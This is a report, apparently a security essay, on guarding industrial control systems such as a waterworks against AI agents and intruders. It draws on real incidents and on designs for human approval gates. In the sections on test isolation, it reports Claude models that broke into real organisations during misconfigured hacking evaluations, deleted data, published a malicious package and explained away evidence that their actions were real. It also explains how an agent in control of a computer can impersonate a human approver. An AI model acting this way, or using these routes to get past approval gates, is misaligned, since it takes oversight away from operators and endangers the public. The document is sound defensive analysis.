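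Forgotten routes are hard to find. CISA says that automated tools for listing equipment may give only partial results on highly segmented networks, and that an active scan can knock an old device offline. The plants that have worked hardest to separate their networks may therefore have the most trouble confirming that the networks are separate.

### Isolation that nobody checked

Anthropic had this problem with its own test systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, all built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

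The consequences varied:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
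- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and the company found it only in August. A search of some 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as serious. Anthropic had a written record of every step its models took, far more than most plants log, and still took about seven months to learn that this connection had been open.

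Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the partner's systems had been isolated as intended. It also blames the models, which tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm but largely carried on. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence.

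Telling an agent that it is isolated does not isolate it, and may make an accident at a plant worse. Suppose the waterworks tests its agent on a simulated pump but leaves the real PLC's address in one configuration file. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to be careful with the dose. The utility could easily guard against this by trying, from the agent's own computer before every session, to open the connections that should fail, and not starting the session if any of them succeeds.

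The incidents provide less evidence about how an ordinary agent would behave, because the models had been told to hack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had deliberately given its agents internet access, so there was no barrier to fail. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people and systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

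In OpenAI's case, the barrier did exist. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Such breakouts seem to be less common so far. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies reached real systems in tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

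### The Zero Energy test

Open connections and exposed passwords are maintenance failures that a careful owner could avoid. AISI's Zero Energy test, published on 1 December 2026, used a simulated company network, or *cyber range*, whose builders had tried to avoid them. AISI uses the range to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that, unlike AISI's earlier ones, has no deliberate weakness for the model to find. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate account directories for its corporate, management and research computers. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Each model began on a computer with network access but no account, and had to gain administrative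 control of the research systems without human help.

Two OpenAI models managed it every time they finished a run. The figures come from Zorz and from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
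| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The range had taken five months to design and build, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the result a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

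Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the public versions should be less able to do this. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. But Zorz reports that AISI thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' results.

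The range also had a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The result therefore shows less about the outer boundary than about the defences behind it. But specialists had designed this network to be secure and the national authority had helped review the design, yet it still had an unintended link, so a small utility should not assume that its own network has none.

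The absence of defenders is probably the most important caveat, because 15 hours is long enough for someone to notice an intruder and cut the connection. But they might not notice. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on two exercises in which CISA's testers broke deep into the networks of infrastructure organisations. Only one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few for an estimate, but the result gives little reason to think that plants can count on their defenders.

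Zero Energy also contained no industrial equipment. Real control networks are in some ways easier to defend. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, says their devices communicate with a known set of partners, so a new connection should stand out. But much of the equipment is old and has few defences. The closest evidence comes from Cooling Tower, another AISI range, which simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

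### Relying on network barriers alone

The barriers that the models overcame in Zero Energy were accounts, permissions and the programs that enforce them. These are all software, as are the jump host, gateway and firewalls at the waterworks. Such defenses are still worth having, since most of the intruders and agents described so far got in by much simpler means. But an owner can no longer assume that only a well-funded team could get through them. The security levels in IEC 62443 rely on that kind of assumption because they rank attackers by skill and resources, and $168 is a small sum. Owners who chose a low level because they thought no capable attacker would target a small waterworks have reason to reconsider.

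Time limits on sessions may be more useful than they used to be. A one-hour limit would interrupt an attack that needs 15 hours of continuous access, although an intruder who left a program behind could continue after the session closed. Separate directories are still sensible, but the models in Zero Energy gained control of the research systems even though those systems had their own directory.

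The test is not relevant to data diodes, because even a more capable model cannot send a signal through a fibre that has no light source at its end. The waterworks could use this difference to decide where to rely on software. A gateway is adequate for small dose changes within a fixed range, because an agent or intruder that took it over could at worst move the dose to the edge of that range. This holds only if nothing sent over the network can change the range or the PLC code that enforces it.

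## Key switches that must be turned by hand

In 2017, intruders were able to load malicious code onto six safety controllers at a Saudi refinery because staff had left the controllers' key switches in the position that allows new code. The TRITON case, named after the malware, is the best available test of a physical safeguard against a capable attacker.

### What each key position permits

The refinery's safety instrumented system (SIS) used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which have a key switch with four positions. Logix PLCs, made by Rockwell, another large manufacturer, have a switch with three positions, and some of the position names are the same. The comparison below follows *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, by the industrial security company Dragos.

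| Position | Triconex safety controller | Rockwell Logix PLC |
|---|---|---|
| RUN | Runs its program and rejects outside changes, except during windows that the program itself opens | Runs its program and rejects edits |
| REMOTE | Runs its program and accepts new values for variables, but no new logic | Accepts edits while running, and lets the engineering workstation change the mode |
| PROGRAM | Accepts new logic and new values | Stops running its program and accepts edits |
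| STOP | Halts its program and sets most outputs to zero | No such position |

Of the key positions, REMOTE needs the most attention. On a Triconex controller, it still blocks new logic, although Dragos warns that an attacker could abuse the permission to change values. On a Rockwell PLC, REMOTE lets the workstation change the PLC's mode. The key is then not a physical gate, because an intruder who has taken over the workstation can put the PLC into programming mode without going near it. Dragos considers this the most vulnerable of Rockwell's positions because someone can alter the logic while the PLC is running live equipment.

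The PROGRAM position also has different effects on the two controllers. A Rockwell PLC stops running its program in that position, so people soon notice if they have forgotten to turn the key back. A Triconex controller can accept changes in that position while it continues to protect the plant, so nothing about the process shows that the switch is in the wrong place.

### The TRITON attack

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) and a 2019 E&E News investigation identify the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refining and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. The intruders entered its office network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017 at the latest, and possibly much earlier. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that they arrived at least a year before they reached the SIS, and the head of Dragos has dated their arrival to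 2014.

The attackers went from the office through the company's VPN, at hours when few people were watching, and crossed a soundly designed buffer zone with an insecurely configured firewall. They stole administrators' passwords along the way. On 29 May they installed a back door on the workstation that programs the safety controllers. Schneider's instructions say this workstation should connect only to the safety network, so segmentation had failed before the keys mattered.

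A few days later an early version of the malware tripped one controller, and the refinery stopped for a week. Engineers attributed the stoppage to a mechanical fault. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the later shutdown, blames Schneider for that diagnosis in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). Schneider replied that the customer had removed the processors and sent them to its laboratory, and that cutting the power had cleared the memory that could have revealed an attack.

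The intruders therefore had two more months. According to Rhysider, who interviewed Gutmanis and a colleague for his podcast *Darknet Diaries*, the intruders searched the network for controllers set to PROGRAM and found six. They loaded their code, but it had a fault. A Triconex controller runs its program on redundant processors and checks that the copies agree. On the evening of Friday 4 August that check failed, and the six controllers shut the process down safely, as designed. The plant was shut for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

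The attack could have been far worse, because the controllers protected a burner system and a sulphur recovery unit, where an accident could release hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill almost immediately. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), which uses another name for the same malware, notes that disabling an SIS does not by itself disrupt a process that is running normally. But these intruders had also reached the main control system. E&E News' sources think they never meant to cause the August shutdown and wanted to keep their access until they needed it. If so, a bug in the malware exposed them after the network barriers and alarms had failed to. The US government later imposed sanctions on a Russian research institute over the attack and charged one of its programmers.

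### How much protection the keys gave

ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) states that the malware could install itself only when the switch was set to PROGRAM. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the devices staff had left in that mode. Dragos concludes that the attack would have failed if the keys had been in RUN.

That is a good result for a simple switch, since the same intruders got past other defenses. When the plant's security team changed the passwords and began requiring a second login code, the intruders altered the phone numbers in the company's contact lists and captured the codes sent by text message, but they had no comparable way to turn a key.

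CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) found, however, that once the malicious code was installed, it worked with the key in any position, including RUN. The intruders could read and change the controller's memory and run further code while the plant operated normally. If an engineer had noticed the mistake and turned the key back after the installation, the controller would have looked locked, but the intruders could still have sent it commands.

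Both findings can be true because the lock depends on the controller's firmware, which uses the key's position to determine which commands to accept. The key does not appear to break any circuit that a new program needs. The malicious program used a flaw to alter the firmware in memory, and after that the key's position no longer constrained it.

RUN also does not protect every part of the controller. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* describes two flaws in the communication module that connects a Triconex controller to the network, both exploitable with the key in RUN. An attacker could use one to disable the module, which would probably leave the safety logic working. The other could let an attacker replace the module's software with malware. The malware could wait until an engineer turned the key for a legitimate change, then load its own logic into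 the main processors and hide it from the engineering software and the operator screens.

Dragos worked out this possible attack but had not observed it, and Schneider had already fixed the flaws. Dragos still expects other safety controllers with add-on network modules to have similar weaknesses. Dragos's claim that RUN would have stopped TRITON is probably right about the 2017 malware, but it shouldn't be applied to an attacker who is willing to wait for the next maintenance visit.

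### Why keys stay in PROGRAM, and what helps

According to Rhysider, the controllers at Petro Rabigh were a ten-minute walk from the control room. An engineer working alone would make that walk four times for one change: out to turn the key, back to load the program, out to turn the key again, and back. Leaving the key in PROGRAM saves the last two walks and saves the next engineer the first two.

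ICS-CERT's 2017 report adds that some plants have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often, so they can rarely leave the key in RUN permanently. Radiflow's *Usability is key*, a security vendor's blog post, says operators often leave the key in PROGRAM so that engineers can make changes remotely. With Rockwell's switch, the convenient habit is to leave the key in REMOTE. Turning the key straight from PROGRAM to REMOTE doesn't restart the program, so a technician who wants to restart it without logging in has to turn the key to RUN and then back to REMOTE, the permissive position.

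In Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, one industry consultant calls leaving the key in PROGRAM inexcusable. Perhaps it is, but many plants will stop following a rule that takes twenty minutes each time and brings no visible benefit, unless the equipment helps enforce it.

Schneider advises keeping controllers in locked cabinets, never leaving them in PROGRAM, removing and securing the key, and showing an alarm whenever the switch is in PROGRAM. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) circulated the same advice. Petro Rabigh's staff had also left the cabinets unlocked.

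*Removing the key* works only if the lock releases it in RUN and no other position. If the lock releases the key in every position, someone can leave the switch in PROGRAM and walk off with the key, and nobody can switch the controller back to RUN until they find it. With a lock that releases the key only in RUN, a controller left in PROGRAM is also easy to spot, because its key is missing from the key cupboard.

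Petro Rabigh had an alarm, but Idaho National Laboratory reports that operators saw the warnings and dismissed them, because their procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. A key that stays in PROGRAM for weeks produces the same warning every day, so the warning on the day of the attack looked like all the others. An alarm that sounds only when the key changes position would be rarer and more informative. Dragos recommends having the PLC report its key position to the operators, who know when maintenance is due and can question a change before anyone loads code. An attacker could disable that reporting code, so Dragos suggests another alarm that sounds if the code stops running. A lamp wired directly to a spare contact on the switch would be simpler and would not depend on the PLC's software.

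*An automatic return to the locked state*, by a spring or a timer, is the most direct remedy for forgetfulness. But on a Rockwell PLC, going from PROGRAM to RUN starts the program, so a timer that moved the switch could start a pump while someone was working on it. The timer should cancel only the permission to load code and leave the equipment running or stopped as it was. If time runs out during a load, the controller must keep its entire old program.

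### Conditions for a useful physical gate

With these remedies, a gate is locked by default, opens only for a short window and shows its state to people who can react. The Saudi case suggests that the gate must also be enforced at a level below the software it constrains and must record what changed while it was open.

A switch enforced below the software acts on hardware. For example, it could disconnect the controller from the network or cut the line that allows writing to a memory chip. No program can reconnect a cable, but it matters which line the switch cuts. Protecting the stored program would not have kept TRITON out, because the code that altered the firmware existed only in working memory, which a controller must constantly write to. A switch that disconnected the controller from the network would have blocked both the installation and the later commands. With the controller disconnected,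 the operators would need a separate one-way link to receive its readings.

A software check, even a cryptographic one, is weaker than a key switch. Later Triconex controllers verify a digital signature on new programs, but CISA notes that the signing certificates are stored on the programming workstation. An intruder who controls that computer could use them to sign malicious code, so CISA calls the measure a stop-gap at best.

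The short window limits an intruder who has to be at a keyboard at the right moment, but malware waiting on a communication module may need very little time. Turning the key, unlike tapping a security key, does not approve one particular change, so the engineer has to check afterwards what the controller received.

At Petro Rabigh, the malware's installer overwrote itself with an empty program. Gutmanis told Rhysider that the investigators could not read the programs back off the controllers and could only have the engineering software compare them with its own copies. The comparison revealed differences, but it ran on software that the intruders could reach. During the investigation, someone deleted the attack tools from the workstation. The firewall logs in the buffer zone were the most useful record, because the team could use them to trace the sessions back to an outside party.

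A record of each use of the key should be kept where neither the controller nor the workstation can alter it. It should include who took the key, when the switch moved, and which program the controller held before and after. A *fingerprint*, a short value that is computed from a file and changes if anything in the file does, is enough to identify each program. The record could still miss code that exists only in working memory. CISA found that a full reset removes such code, but resetting a safety controller may mean stopping the plant, so owners would have to wait for a planned shutdown.

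### When an agent proposes new PLC code

The agent at the waterworks may write PLC code but not load it. Suppose it proposes a dosing routine that responds faster when the acidity changes. A load that meets these conditions could go as follows:

1. The agent leaves the code in the buffer zone. The PLC's switch is in RUN and the key is in a locked cupboard.
2. The engineer reads the code, tests it on a spare PLC and records the fingerprint of the version she approves.
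3. She signs out the key, tells the operator, disconnects the PLC from the network at the cabinet and turns the switch. A lamp lights in the control room.
4. She loads the code from a laptop that the agent cannot reach, and checks that the program in the PLC has the fingerprint she recorded.
5. She turns the switch back, which releases the key, and reconnects the network.

The agent cannot load code at any other time, and if it swaps the file after the review, the fingerprint will no longer match. The same limits apply to an intruder using the agent's access. But only step 2 can catch faults in the code itself.

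Faults that would weaken the gate deserve particular attention. On a Triconex controller, the program can open windows for outside changes to variables while the key is in RUN. New code could include such a window, by mistake or on purpose, and anyone who later inspected the key would still find it in RUN. The alarm that Dragos recommends and the upper limit on the dose are also part of the PLC's program. If the new code adds a window or changes the alarm or the limit, the engineer should ask why a faster dosing routine needs that change.

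It also helps to have some protection that contains no code. Jeffries and colleagues recommend pressure relief valves and relay-based safety circuits, which are much harder to attack over a network. A simple electrical cut-off on the dosing pump is another example, and no program the agent writes can remove it.

The utility must also choose a normal key position that still lets the agent adjust the dose. On a switch like the Triconex one, this would be REMOTE, where the controller accepts new values but no new logic. On a Rockwell PLC, REMOTE would allow both, so the key should stay in RUN, where operator software can normally still change set points. Because the same label can allow different changes on different controllers, the utility should confirm what each position allows on its own model.

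The number of proposals may be the hardest thing to manage. An agent can write code changes much faster than a small utility's engineer can review them, and she has to go to the cabinet to load each one. If proposals arrive daily, she will be under the same pressure as the staff at Petro Rabigh to leave the switch open. The utility could collect the proposals and load them once a month, except for urgent repairs. She would then turn the key about twelve times a year, and an alarm at any other time would justify a phone call.

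## Approval on a device the agent cannot reach

Requiring a walk to the cabinet is reasonable for code that changes once a month. It is less reasonable for an on-call engineer at two in the morning, when the waterworks' agent requests permission to raise a dose. She would rather approve the change from home, but then the utility has to know that the answer came from her and not from the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues define the kind of gate this requires, which they call an *inalienable human-in-the-loop* (I-HITL), and prove which arrangements can provide one.

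### Why the agent can answer for the person

Their model has three parties. The *human* reads requests and decides. The *platform* is the computer that runs the agent, and the human uses it too. The *service*, such as a bank's server or the waterworks' gateway, carries out an action once it has accepted an approval. The team assumes that the agent controls the platform completely, so it can read, change, invent or withhold any message that passes through. They defend this harsh assumption by pointing out that agents have already escaped test environments and that language models can find unknown flaws in operating systems.

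A protocol has to meet two requirements. *Completeness* means the service accepts an honest person's approval. *Approval-binding* means the service never accepts an approval for an action unless the person saw that action and agreed to it. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a service that refuses every approval satisfies approval-binding but not completeness.

If every message between the human and the service passes through the platform, no protocol can meet both requirements. The proof is short:

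1. Any protocol has to tell the human how to respond, for example "if you agree, type in the code you were sent".
2. The agent runs its own copy of those instructions and feeds it every message meant for the human.
3. It sets the copy to agree and passes the copy's replies to the service.
4. The service receives exactly what it would have received from a real person who agreed. Completeness obliges it to accept, although the real person has seen nothing.

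Longer codes don't help, and the result would hold even for someone who could do cryptography in her head. It depends on the agent being able to imitate her, so it would not apply to a puzzle that only people can solve. However, Breckenridge and colleagues expect that agents could have solved the puzzles encountered in testing.

The proof also assumes that the human and the service share no secret beforehand. A password would therefore defeat the imitation only until she first typed it into the platform, which would give it to the agent. A printed list of single-use codes lasts longer, but the codes don't depend on the action. The agent can show her a harmless request, wait for her to enter the next code, and use it to approve a harmful request.

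Existing products have this weakness. The same team got agents past gates on a digital wallet, a shopping site and a coding tool.

### What a trusted device has to provide

The solution is to add a fourth party, a *trusted entity* that behaves honestly and that the agent does not control. It may be a device the person carries, secure hardware inside the platform, or even a place, such as a bank branch where people deal face to face. It need not be a second device. In their experiments, Kodathala and colleagues found that a second device added no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the same computer.

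A trusted device is necessary but not enough. According to the theorem, a secure protocol exists if and only if the device has a protected link on each side:

- **Person and device.** Either the device can show the person something the agent cannot read, or the person can enter something on the device that the agent cannot forge.
- **Device and service.** Either the service can send the device something the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something the agent cannot forge.

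If the engineer's device has a private screen, it could show "14 milligrams per litre" beside a fresh random code. If she agrees, she types the value and the code into her ordinary computer, which passes them back to the device, and the device signs the approval. The agent may see the code once she types it, but it could not have produced the code without her, and the device accepts the code only for that value.

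If the agent cannot forge input to the device, she could enter "14" on the device's own keypad. A device with a single button also needs a screen that the agent cannot fake, because a press conveys only "yes". Otherwise the agent could show her 11 on the computer while the device signs 110.

The device usually signs with a secret key, and the service checks the signature with a matching public key that it received at enrolment. If the agent can register its own public key at enrolment, the service will accept every later signature from the agent as the user's. Attestation prevents this by proving that the key came from inside a genuine device. A bank can do without attestation by writing a secret into a card and delivering the card outside the platform.

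The theorem does not rule out the agent delaying or dropping a request. The model also assumes that the service is out of the agent's reach and executes exactly what the person approved. A PLC that accepts commands from any machine on its network does not meet these assumptions, so the waterworks would have to check approvals in its gateway and close every other route to the PLC.

### Honest approvers and those who delegate

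An engineer who gets many requests at night may be tempted to let the agent approve them for her. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore test each device against two standards. *Weak I-HITL* holds if the approver uses the device as intended. *Strong I-HITL* holds even if she tries to give the agent the means to approve. Under strong I-HITL she can still approve something harmful, but she cannot credibly blame the agent for the approval afterwards.

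Few of the devices that Breckenridge and colleagues classify pass either test:

| Device | Honest approver | Approver who delegates | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed or texted code | Fails | Fails | The agent may be able to read the code |
| App that generates six-digit codes | Fails | Fails | The agent can copy the secret at set-up |
| Security key without a screen | Fails | Fails | The key cannot show what it signs |
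| Push-approval app | Fails | Fails | The service cannot verify whose key it is |
| World app (proof of personhood) | Fails | Fails | Software can imitate the confirming tap |
| Bank card reader with keypad | Passes | Fails | The owner can leave the card in a connected reader |
| Wultra Talisman | Passes | Passes | Own screen and keypad, attested key |
| Ledger wallet with Countersign | Passes | Passes | Own screen and buttons, attested key |
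| Phone with Countersign | Passes | Passes | Attested key and fingerprint or face check; needs an intact operating system |

Code-generating apps fail as a safeguard, even though the codes appear on a separate phone. The service delivers the underlying secret in a QR code on the platform's screen, so an agent that is present at set-up can generate the same codes itself. The app also never shows what action a code will approve.

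A screenless security key, by contrast, has a trustworthy link to the service through its attested key, and software cannot press its button. But it cannot show the action being approved, so the person has to rely on the platform to describe it.

Push-approval apps come closer to passing. Breckenridge and colleagues considered Duo Mobile under its strictest settings, which require a fingerprint or face check for every approval and allow no fallback to text messages. Duo Mobile fails at enrolment, because the activation code appears on the platform, where an agent can read it and enrol its own key. A service could get strong I-HITL on Android if it trusted Duo to check its devices and report honestly, but it could not verify that Duo had done so. Some companies may find that acceptable, since they already trust their login provider with a great deal.

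To approve a transaction with a bank card reader, the customer enters the details and a PIN on the reader, which returns a code for that transaction. This protects an honest customer, but one who wants to delegate can let the agent approve transactions by putting the card in a reader connected to the computer and giving the agent the PIN.

Banks and companies issue the Talisman, a USB device with its own screen, keypad and secure chip. Ledger's cryptocurrency wallets need a purpose-built app to qualify. The only phone app that qualifies is the team's own. The team judged some closed-source rivals from documentation and assumptions, so vendors may dispute individual rows.

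### Countersign, a phone app that can pass

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype, Countersign, to show that ordinary phones can meet the conditions. On Android, the phone creates a signing key inside protected hardware that the key cannot leave. A certificate traceable to Google confirms where the key is, which app created it, and that every use requires a fingerprint or face check. When a request arrives, the app displays its exact text, the person scans a fingerprint, and the hardware signs that text. With each approval, Google also supplies a new signed statement that the app is genuine and the operating system is unmodified.

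This design accounts for an agent running on the same phone. Phone agents often work through accessibility tools, which can read any app's window and simulate taps. Such an agent could read the approval request but not approve it, because the fingerprint sensor sends its result directly to the protected hardware. Countersign also stops other apps from drawing over its screen.

The protected hardware can confirm that a fingerprint matched but not what was on the screen. An intruder who took over the operating system could make the phone show the engineer 14 while sending 140 to the hardware to be signed. Android used to avoid this problem with a feature that drew the prompt in protected hardware, but it was discontinued because few apps used it and it cost too much to maintain. The iPhone version requires even more trust, because Apple's attestation does not show whether someone has removed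 the phone's built-in restrictions, and only the app enforces the fingerprint or face check. A Ledger wallet avoids these problems because the app runs on its secure chip, where the agent cannot run code.

The team ran all three versions on real devices. The core logic took about 1,000 lines of code for the service and 150 for each app, so such a gate is not very hard to build. Countersign deliberately has no way to recover a lost key, because a backup would let the owner give the agent a copy. An engineer who loses her phone has to enrol another. The utility should enrol a second device in advance so that nobody is tempted to fall back on a texted code in an emergency.

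### Backchannel approval requests

Login companies already sell a way to send an agent's request to a person's phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define the standard behind it, known as CIBA. Their examples include a bank teller's computer and a petrol pump, where a customer approves on her own phone something that began on someone else's machine. With an agent, it works like this:

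1. The agent's software sends a request to a login provider, naming the person and the permission it wants.
2. The provider returns a reference number and contacts the person on her own device.
3. She proves her identity and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the agent's software receives an access token, a credential that the target system accepts.

The request bypasses the agent's computer, as the theorem requires. But Fernandez and colleagues let the provider decide how to contact and authenticate the person, so CIBA alone doesn't determine whether a gate is secure.

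Auth0's *Asynchronous authorization* describes its version of CIBA as a secure human-in-the-loop mechanism for AI agents. By default, Auth0 sends a push notification to its own phone app, but customers can pay extra for an email with a link that opens in a browser. With the email option, an agent that can use both the inbox and a signed-in browser can approve its own request. Auth0 recommends push over email, but its stated reason is phishing. Breckenridge and colleagues did not classify Auth0's app, but Duo's weakness suggests that buyers should ask whether an agent could enrol its own phone and how the service would find out.

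Descope's *CIBA for AI Agents With Claude Code Hooks*, a tutorial whose code developers may copy, offers email as the only approval channel. Descope presents this as approval on a separate device, but the owner may well open the emailed link on the laptop that runs the coding agent. In the sample code, the agent also supplies the address that the request goes to, and the server checks that the resulting token is valid and covers file reading, but not who approved it. An agent with access to any other enrolled account could therefore send the request there and approve it.

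NIST prohibits email for out-of-band authentication in its login guidelines. It allows the separate channel to end on the same device as the main one, as long as the device does not leak information between them without the owner's participation. An agent that reads its user's messages breaks this condition.

CIBA also has an optional *binding message*, a short text that appears on both devices so that the person can match them. NIST no longer accepts logins that rely on this comparison, because people tend to approve without comparing. It requires users to copy a code from one device to the other instead. Agents add another problem, because the requesting software writes the binding message. Auth0 can show more precise details, such as a payment of $50 to a named company, but these also come from the agent's side. They protect the approver only if the target system will execute only the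 action shown.

### Security keys and the YubiKey 5.8

A *passkey* is a secret key for one website. A phone or a security key uses it to sign a fresh challenge each time the owner logs in. The browser identifies the site to the device, so a fake site cannot obtain a signature that works on the real one. Yubico's YubiKey is a small security key with a touch contact and no screen.

Yubico, IBM and Auth0 have combined a YubiKey with CIBA, according to *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (IT Brief, March 2026). In an account co-written with Yubico, Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, gives the example of an agent attempting a $500,000 transfer. Auth0 sends the details to the responsible manager, who taps her key to approve. Kaul and Yubico claim that the tap proves the approver's physical presence and that nobody can replay or remotely manipulate the authorization.

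The claim about replay is sound, since each signature answers a fresh challenge. The claim about manipulation is true only of the tap itself. If the manager reads the request on a computer that the agent controls, she may see a $500 payment to a familiar supplier while her tap approves a different transaction. If she reads it on a phone the agent cannot reach, the design could satisfy the theorem, provided that the service checks that her signature covers what the phone displayed. The protection against manipulation then comes from the phone's screen, not the key. Physical presence also means only presence beside the key, which may be at the manager's home.

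Yubico (2026) announced a more ambitious version, the YubiKey 5.8, on 21 July. An ordinary passkey signature wraps the site's challenge in a fixed format that only login systems use. The YubiKey 5.8 can sign any data a program gives it, and it needs a touch for each signature. Lundberg's original proposal to W3C, the web's standards body, separates the signing key from the login key so that nobody can disguise a login challenge as a document and get it signed. The feature is still a preview, and Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* warns developers not to use it in production.

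Yubico's product chief presents the new key as a way to verify human intent. An article excerpted on the website of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, goes further, saying that a touch proves "that a human consciously authorized that specific action". The evidence so far comes from prototypes. Yubico's *Code and connections* describes a hackathon where developers required a tap before an agent could transfer money or modify a database. Some showed that changing a single byte after approval invalidated the signature.

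Having the key sign the request improves on an ordinary tap because the service can refuse any action that differs from the signed one, and an auditor can later check what the key signed. But this protects the request only after the tap. If the agent substitutes a harmful request beforehand, it will get a valid signature for it. The program typically sends the key only a fingerprint of the request, so the key never receives the amount or the payee, and it has no screen to show them on. The signature shows that "this key approved these exact canonical bytes", as one participant put it, but it cannot show that the person knew what those bytes meant.

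Another hackathon project used a single touch to authorise a fleet of agents for a period. That may help identify the agents, but it is nearly the opposite of approving each action.

### Giving the agent a key of its own

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) addresses a related problem, which is that agents usually borrow their users' passwords and access tokens, and anyone who steals these can use them. A separate program on the agent's machine holds the agent's own keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The agent can request signatures but never has access to the keys.

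The person signs a *mandate* with her passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, when its authority expires, and which actions need fresh approval. For those actions, the authenticator sends a summary of the action to her own device, and her passkey signs a fingerprint of that one action. Services can also set requirements by *assurance level*. The levels run from 0, for keys held in ordinary software, to 3, for hardware that also isolates the agent's code. A package registry might require level 2 and human approval before it accepts a new release.

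Much of the benefit comes from the actions that need no approval. An agent diverted by a prompt injection could misuse only the services in its mandate, and malware could not copy its keys to another computer. The approval step is less secure than the theorem requires, because the program that writes the summary runs on the agent's machine. Ganesan does not consider attackers with administrator privileges on that machine, whereas Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent has taken over everything. An agent with those privileges could send the person a reassuring summary with the fingerprint of a different action. Isolating the authenticator in cloud hardware would make this harder. Ganesan has not yet built the full system or formally verified it.

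### What being on site adds

A phone with Countersign can confirm that the engineer saw "14 milligrams per litre" and approved it, wherever she was. Requiring her to be at the pump could still help.

A control wired to the pump would protect against a compromised phone because it does not depend on her phone at all. Attestation describes a phone at only one moment. Android phones measure their software only when they start up, so an attack on the running system could go unnoticed until the next restart. An iPhone may go unchecked from enrolment onwards. But a dedicated device with its own screen, kept on her bedside table, would provide much of the same protection as the wired control. The risk of a hacked phone is therefore a better reason to buy such a device than to make her drive to the plant.

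The stronger reason is that she can see the equipment. The theorem guarantees that she agreed to 14, but 14 may be the wrong dose. At home she has to judge it from sensor readings sent over the network, which could be wrong because of a faulty sensor or an intruder. At the plant she can check the readings against the water and the pump. An approval device can't make that check for her, however well its maker protects the key.

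A control at the pump also covers routes that bypass the gateway. Her signature would not stop an intruder who reaches the PLC through a forgotten modem, because the PLC does not check for it. A switch that physically blocks dose changes would stop that intruder too.

An engineer on site still needs a trustworthy display. A plain button beside the pump, like a YubiKey, proves that somebody agreed but not what they agreed to. If the engineer reads the proposed dose on an operator screen that an intruder controls, she may unknowingly approve ten times that amount. The pump could have its own small display showing the pending value. More simply, she could set the dose by hand on the pump's keypad, so that the agent only gives advice and has no command to send.

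## Showing the approver the exact action and executing only that action

A display on the pump helps the engineer only if the pump then applies the dose she read. European payment providers must solve the same problem for online payments, under a rule called *dynamic linking*. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to use an approval code specific to both, so that changing either one makes the code invalid. The provider may accept each code only once and must protect what the payer's screen shows from tampering.

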